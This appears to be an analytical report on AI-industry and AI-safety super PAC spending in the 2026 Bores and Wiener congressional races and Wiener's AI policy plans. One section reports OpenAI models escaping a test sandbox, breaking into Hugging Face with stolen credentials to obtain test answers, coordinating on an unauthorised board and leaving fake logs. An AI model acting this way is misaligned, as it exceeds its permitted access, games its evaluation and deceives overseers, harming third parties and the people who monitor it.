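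Calvin and Carson both have an interest in this account, and the polls only partially support it. A poll in early February did put Bores at 9 percent, but it also put Lasher at 8 percent, and by June Lasher had gained more than Bores without any AI company attacking him. Both men were little known at first, and a third of voters were undecided, so Bores would probably have risen anyway. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, judged it unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores, which seems right.

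Leading the Future's conduct is better evidence that the plan disappointed the people behind it. The network did not celebrate the result, and its election night statement did not name Bores. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign of this kind. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the network might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher could be worse for the industry.

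Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed talk of a strategic victory. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. He also said, in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), that both networks were trying to send a signal to other politicians as well as to win a seat. Leading the Future wanted to show them that writing an AI law without the industry's consent is dangerous, while Public First wanted to show that its allies would help them.

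On this view, it matters less that Lasher agreed with Bores. Carson had said before the vote that "we win either way", and on policy that was roughly true. But that meant Public First's $12 million did very little to change how the district's next representative would vote on AI. The money mainly paid for a signal, which legislators could read in two ways, because the AI safety movement outspent the industry by more than two to one and its candidate still lost. If the race did frighten any legislators, the effect would be bills they never introduced, which are very hard to count.

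The simplest explanation is that local factors decided the race. Lasher had the support of Nadler, the retiring congressman, and the governor, as well as money from Bloomberg. He won the Upper West Side comfortably, as a successor to Nadler might expect to, and also did well on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly. Rogelberg described Lasher as the expected winner, though Bores had narrowly led in three of four polls in May.

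Establishment support did not guarantee victory in New York that night, as challengers from the left beat two sitting members of Congress elsewhere in the city. But those races depended on voters' views of Israel and on the appeal of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who made no endorsement in the 12th district, where none of the leading candidates came from his wing of the party. The local explanation therefore still accounts for more of the result than either story about AI money. The ads may also have mattered. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead, and $8 million of attack ads could plausibly have moved that many people toward or away from him.

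There seems to be no public poll asking the district's Democrats how much AI mattered to their vote. National polls suggest that it did not matter much to most people. Rogelberg reported that in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. An NBC News poll in March found that 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Many voters, then, would have agreed with Bores about AI without choosing a candidate on that basis. But Manhattan Democrats had watched months of ads about AI and may have given it more weight than voters nationally did.

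### How the two contests compare

| | Bores in New York | Wiener in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Prior fame | In the Assembly since 2023; 9 to 20 percent in February polls | In the state Senate for about nine years; known nationally for housing laws |
| Main rivals on AI | Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a data centre moratorium | Chakrabarti and Chan wanted regulation and a data centre moratorium |
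| AI money in support | More than $18 million | $500,000 in the primary, given to Abundant Future |
| AI money against | About $8 million | None on record |
| Other large sums | $10 million for Lasher from a Bloomberg-backed super PAC | Nearly $10 million of Chakrabarti's own money by mid-May |
| Endorsements | Nadler and Hochul for Lasher; several large unions for Bores | State Democratic Party for Wiener; Pelosi and most city unions for Chan |
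| Electoral system | Democrats-only primary; most votes wins | Top-two primary open to all voters, then November |
| AI in the candidate's message | A central theme | One policy among many |

None of the main candidates in either race ran against AI regulation, so voters in neither primary had to choose between strict and light rules. In both races, the retiring member of Congress endorsed a rival of the AI bill's author. But Nadler's choice had $10 million of outside help from Bloomberg's side. Chan had far less money, and 48 Hills reported that the outside group supporting her got all its funds from labour unions.

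Wiener also had much more to run on than Bores. Mission Local (2025) reported that in his first public interview as a candidate, in November 2025, he discussed his housing and health care bills, the failings of national Democrats and the limits he would put on aid to Israel. San Francisco voters already had an opinion of him before anyone spent money on the race. Most people in Bores's district were hearing about Bores for the first time, often from an ad about AI that one of the two networks had paid for, so attacks on his AI record targeted most of what they knew about him.

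A candidate who finishes second in the primary advances to November in California but is eliminated in New York. Bores was eliminated with a larger share of the vote than Chan, who advanced. Wiener did not need this protection, since his 40.7 percent would also have won under New York's rules. But it made him a poor target in the spring, because to eliminate him in June, an opponent would have had to push him below third-placed Chakrabarti, who had about 15 percent in the early count.

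### Why Leading the Future left Wiener alone

Federal filings show no sign that Leading the Future ever spent money for or against Wiener. As of 27 November 2026, Transformer's tracker listed no spending by pro-industry super PACs in his district. Such groups did spend elsewhere in California, including about $599,000 to support the Democrat Jimmy Panetta and $400,000 to support the Republican Jay Obernolte. The tracker covers only selected committees, so it could miss spending by others.

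Wiener was an obvious target for a network that wants federal rules to replace state ones. He had written the best-known state AI law in the country and promised to defend such laws in Congress. He was already running when the network chose to target Bores. The network also had money left for the autumn, with $31.5 million on hand at the end of June after transferring $20 million to its two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

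Leading the Future does not appear to have said publicly why it stayed out of Wiener's race, so any explanation is conjecture. The obvious explanation is the backlash in New York, which fits what Politico's source said about avoiding another such campaign. But the backlash explains the group's absence in the autumn better than in the spring, since Wiener's primary took place three weeks before Bores lost. There were already signs by then that the attacks were helping Bores, though, and the network may have noticed them.

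Leading the Future may also have decided that Wiener was too well known to beat, or that his rivals would be worse, since Chakrabarti had the stricter AI plan. But Lasher's views did not stop the network from attacking Bores, which counts against the second explanation. Taxes may have made the difference, because Wiener had publicly opposed the same two taxes as Abundant Future's tech donors. Leading the Future's donors are also in tech and may have seen little point in helping to elect Chakrabarti.

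## The general election and Wiener's AI plans for Congress, June to December 2026

Wiener beat Connie Chan by 11 points in the June primary, but almost 30 percent of voters had chosen other candidates, and Chan hoped to win over most of the left-wing voters in that group. Two summer polls suggested the race was closer than the primary. The Washington Examiner's *As Pelosi's exit nears, San Francisco Democratic candidates fight* reported that Wiener led by 39 to 38 percent in late June, with 23 percent undecided, and by 45 to 40 percent in mid-July. A sponsor called Fair Housing paid for the June poll and Chan's campaign paid for the July one, so neither is as reliable as an independent survey.

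### How the candidates differed on AI

Both candidates wanted Congress to regulate AI, but Chan worried most about workers. In April she had said that she was "skeptical" about AI and would try to limit the jobs lost to it, according to Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener's newest tactic*.

Her most concrete proposal was a national moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed comprehensive rules on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects. In Mission Local's *Meet the S.F. congressional candidates* (2026), she said that America could lead in AI without making working people bear the costs. She also pointed out that only she had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to put people first and hold AI companies accountable.

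Wiener opposed a blanket moratorium on new data centres, arguing that AI companies would build abroad and the United States would have less leverage over them. He did want rules on where companies could build data centres and on their effect on electricity bills. His worry about leverage is reasonable if the government wants to limit how much computing power companies use, since it can inspect a data centre in Texas much more easily than one overseas. It matters less for rules like SB 53's, which apply to the developer rather than its data centres.

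Wiener's main argument was his experience. He told Mission Local that he was the only candidate who had shown he could take on the big technology companies and pass real regulation. His spokesman, Joe Arellano, told Gazetteer SF that Wiener "won't be learning on the job like Supervisor Chan". Chan had not passed a comparable law, though a city supervisor has much less opportunity than a state senator to regulate AI developers.

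Some of Wiener's supporters presented him as the candidate friendlier to AI. In *Fake Outrage Season Is Here* (2026), GrowSF, a local political group that endorsed him, invited people who worked in AI to help defeat "anti-datacenter, anti-AI Connie Chan." Two years earlier, much of the AI industry had fought Wiener over SB 1047.

### The summer's break-ins and the gap in SB 53

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack.

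KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the breach happened. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It kept them in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

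The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated the attack. About 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents had found an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Some of the agents' activity logs were fake. OpenAI let the investigators examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or response.

KQED gave two reasons why SB 53 did not require this incident to be reported. The attack did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and it happened during the kind of safety evaluation that the law excludes. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether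 any company was complying with the law.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also entered outside companies' systems without permission, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

Legislators had weakened the bill's requirement to report hacking before they passed it, as the San Francisco Public Press reported at the time. The stronger wording might not have helped, because it may have covered only attacks on an AI company and not attacks by its own models.

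In July, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, although he did not consider the work finished. By September he was emphasising SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local, saying he believed the bill would have covered the attack.

He is probably right. SB 1047 would have required a report if a model's unrequested behaviour clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. OpenAI could have argued that stealing test answers did not raise that risk, but the escape would have been hard to dismiss. The bill's yearly outside audits would also have given California information without needing OpenAI's permission.

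Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two Democrats in Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level. OpenAI's leaders, who had also opposed SB 1047, now wanted California to strengthen SB 53.

The incidents made Wiener's 2024 warnings look much better founded, but they also exposed a gap in the law that his campaign was offering as proof of his effectiveness.

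### The call for a pacing agreement

On 3 September Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, called on AI companies to slow down together. Didech had written an Illinois law that requires outside safety audits, a requirement that legislators had removed from SB 53. Wiener's office published the proposal in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

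The three lawmakers wanted the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The companies would limit how fast they developed more powerful models until safety research caught up, and independent third parties would check that they kept to the agreement. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors, but it has less reason to race if it can see from these checks that the others have slowed down too.

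The proposal was a request with no legal force. The lawmakers said that it would not replace government action but that companies could act while governments were still working on laws.

Wiener did not support the complete pause that Senator Bernie Sanders and others wanted. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone could already download and modify open models, many of them from overseas. Overseas models are also a problem for his own proposal, since foreign developers might not join the agreement, but this matters less if the most dangerous models come from the few companies that would sign.

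### "Bought and paid for by Big AI"

In early August, Wiener's campaign launched ConnieChan.ai, a chatbot that posed as Chan and mocked her record on housing, transit and policing. It ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and the campaign advertised it on billboards. Arellano told Gazetteer SF that the campaign wanted to "lean into the AI craze overtaking the city".

The plan went badly. 48 Hills' *Wiener's racist, sexist Anthropic AI chatbot attacks Chan* (2026) reported that the bot had joked, in Chan's voice, that her accent was too thick for her to understand herself. Chan was born in Hong Kong and moved to the United States as a teenager. Pelosi and other leading Democrats condemned the site.

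Wiener at first defended the chatbot as parody, according to Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026). He then accused Chan's staff of flooding it with "malicious" questions about her race, accent and citizenship, which Chan denied. His campaign said the bot had rejected these attempts, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the bot's answer about her accent. On 7 August he announced that he had taken the site down and apologised, saying the experiment had "missed the mark". By his campaign's count, the bot had received more than 5,000 questions in 27 hours.

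David Evan Harris, a lecturer at UC Berkeley, told Axios that the campaign should have expected offensive answers because researchers had already documented bias in such systems. He also saw a contradiction in a prominent figure in AI policy using the technology this way. The episode is the clearest case of AI causing Wiener trouble in the general election, though the trouble came from his use of AI rather than his AI legislation.

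Chan's spokesman, Ian Krager, said the chatbot showed that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI". The chatbot is poor evidence for that, because a campaign that builds one on Claude is Anthropic's customer, and Krager did not point to any sign that Anthropic had supplied the service as a favour.

The outside spending is better evidence. The Public First network, whose best-known donor is Anthropic, had put $500,000 into Abundant Future before the primary. By November the network's support for Wiener had reached more than $3 million, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's interview with him. If that total includes the earlier $500,000, most of the money arrived after the primary. The total was about ten times what employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had given Wiener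 directly by June.

Newsroom America misleadingly says that Wiener's campaign "received" the $3 million. Federal law bars nonprofit corporations such as Public First Action from giving money to candidates for Congress, so this was outside spending. Gazetteer SF corrected its own story with a note that Wiener's campaign had taken no money directly from Anthropic or the PAC it funded.

According to Newsroom America, Wiener answered that the network backed him because he was the first American legislator to write and pass an AI law. He introduced SB 1047 more than a year before the network existed, which supports his account. He also called for a pacing agreement that would have Anthropic slow down along with its competitors. But his record can't fully answer Chan's concern, which was partly about the future. A member of Congress may hesitate to oppose a group that has spent $3 million on one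 election and could spend against him in the next.

Chan pressed the point at an October debate, Zhou (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*. That month the candidates also argued on stage over the San Francisco Public Press's AI coverage. Stoll (2026) wrote in the Public Press article *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates* that their argument had obscured the facts.

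### What voters heard, and how they voted

People were talking about AI more by the autumn. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly quit, which spread alarm about companies "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. In *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (2026), Pho reported that canvassers were preparing for more difficult conversations about AI than the general questions they might have heard a few months earlier.

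This suggests that voters were paying more attention to AI, but not that it changed their votes. There seems to be no public polling on how much AI mattered to San Franciscans' choice. GrowSF argued that voters cared about housing costs, safe streets, transit and schools, and that both campaigns should discuss those instead of the chatbot dispute. GrowSF wanted to end a bad week for Wiener, but its list matches much of what his campaign emphasised.

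Wiener's campaign asked on a page of its website, *More Information*, whether San Francisco would send someone who "can get things done" to Washington or "just another do-nothing Democrat". It included a section called "Framing" and explained how "voters need to understand the race". Campaigns often publish such pages to give friendly super PACs their preferred message without coordinating privately. Wiener's AI laws, like his housing laws, fitted that message as examples of getting things done.

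The candidates also disagreed about the proposed tax on California's billionaires. Chan supported it. Wiener took no position at an early debate, according to Mission Local, but The Intercept later reported that he opposed it. Israel had also divided the field before the primary. At a debate that spring, Wiener said he would oppose selling it offensive weapons, while Chan would not take a position on defensive ones, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Senator Adam Schiff and Khanna supported Chan, as did Pelosi and most of the city's unions. The San Francisco Chronicle and the Sierra Club endorsed Wiener.

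Chan conceded on 4 November, the day after the election. At that point Wiener led 55.5 to 44.5 percent, according to *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026). Officials were still counting ballots, so the certified result may differ slightly.

Wiener led by 11 points, the same margin as in the primary. Each candidate's share rose by 14.8 points, which is consistent with an even split among supporters of Chakrabarti and the minor candidates. But more people vote in November than in June, so the totals don't show how individual voters moved. Chan needed to win far more of the remaining vote than Wiener did, and neither Pelosi's endorsement nor the "Big AI" charge gave her that advantage.

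### The AI networks in the midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future's largest expense in a competitive race in November was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. It had just over $20 million left at the end. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

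Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own side also had losses. Fortune counted the closest races and found that most of the Republicans supported by either network had lost. Democrats won the House that night, so many of these candidates may have lost because they were Republicans, regardless of what the AI groups spent.

Voters were clearer about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures across the country. Chan's moratorium may therefore have been closer to public opinion than Wiener's position, although people who vote against a data centre near their homes may not want a national ban.

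### Wiener's plans for Congress

Wiener spoke to MIT Technology Review within hours of news organisations declaring his victory. METR had just published a report that many people took as evidence of recursive self-improvement at Anthropic, meaning that AI was contributing significantly to its own development. Wiener called the report "very concerning". He later told the magazine, "We need to slow this down," and warned that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster".

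According to Newsroom America, Wiener wants Congress to create a powerful federal regulator and to require testing, audits, whistleblower protections and a "kill switch". SB 1047 had included the last three, but SB 53 dropped or reduced them. He cited legislation from Khanna as a model for the regulator. Khanna had opposed SB 1047 and endorsed Chan. Wiener opposes broad federal preemption of state AI laws because he thinks states should be free to try different rules.

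Wiener went further on 3 December, telling an Axios event in San Francisco that the new Congress should take "very strong action" on AI within its first 100 days, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*. He called self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control" and wanted to block it at least until strong guardrails existed. He also wanted Congress to cap the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, leaving more for consumer products and safety research.

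These proposals are much stricter than the platform he published in May, under which a court could halt a company's development only after repeated, wilful violations. In September he was still asking companies to slow down voluntarily. A cap on computing power would also bring him closer to Chan, because both the cap and her moratorium, which would have restricted new data centres, limit AI development directly. The main difference is that under his cap, companies could keep building data centres to run products for customers.

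Neyman, the AI safety researcher who had recommended donating to Wiener, had expected him to put housing and economic growth ahead of AI in Congress. So far Wiener has talked as if AI comes first, or close to it. In November he wrote that regulating AI must be one of the new Congress's top priorities.

Pho (2026) noted in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that Wiener joins a Democratic majority that seems ready to regulate AI, but as a freshman he has no guaranteed influence over what it does. He wants a seat on a select committee on AI, if Democrats form one. Select committees usually investigate and make recommendations, while permanent committees write the bills.

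President Trump is a larger obstacle. He has called fears of catastrophic AI risk a "hoax", and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he was only "cautiously optimistic" and hoped it would not take a disaster to change Trump's mind.
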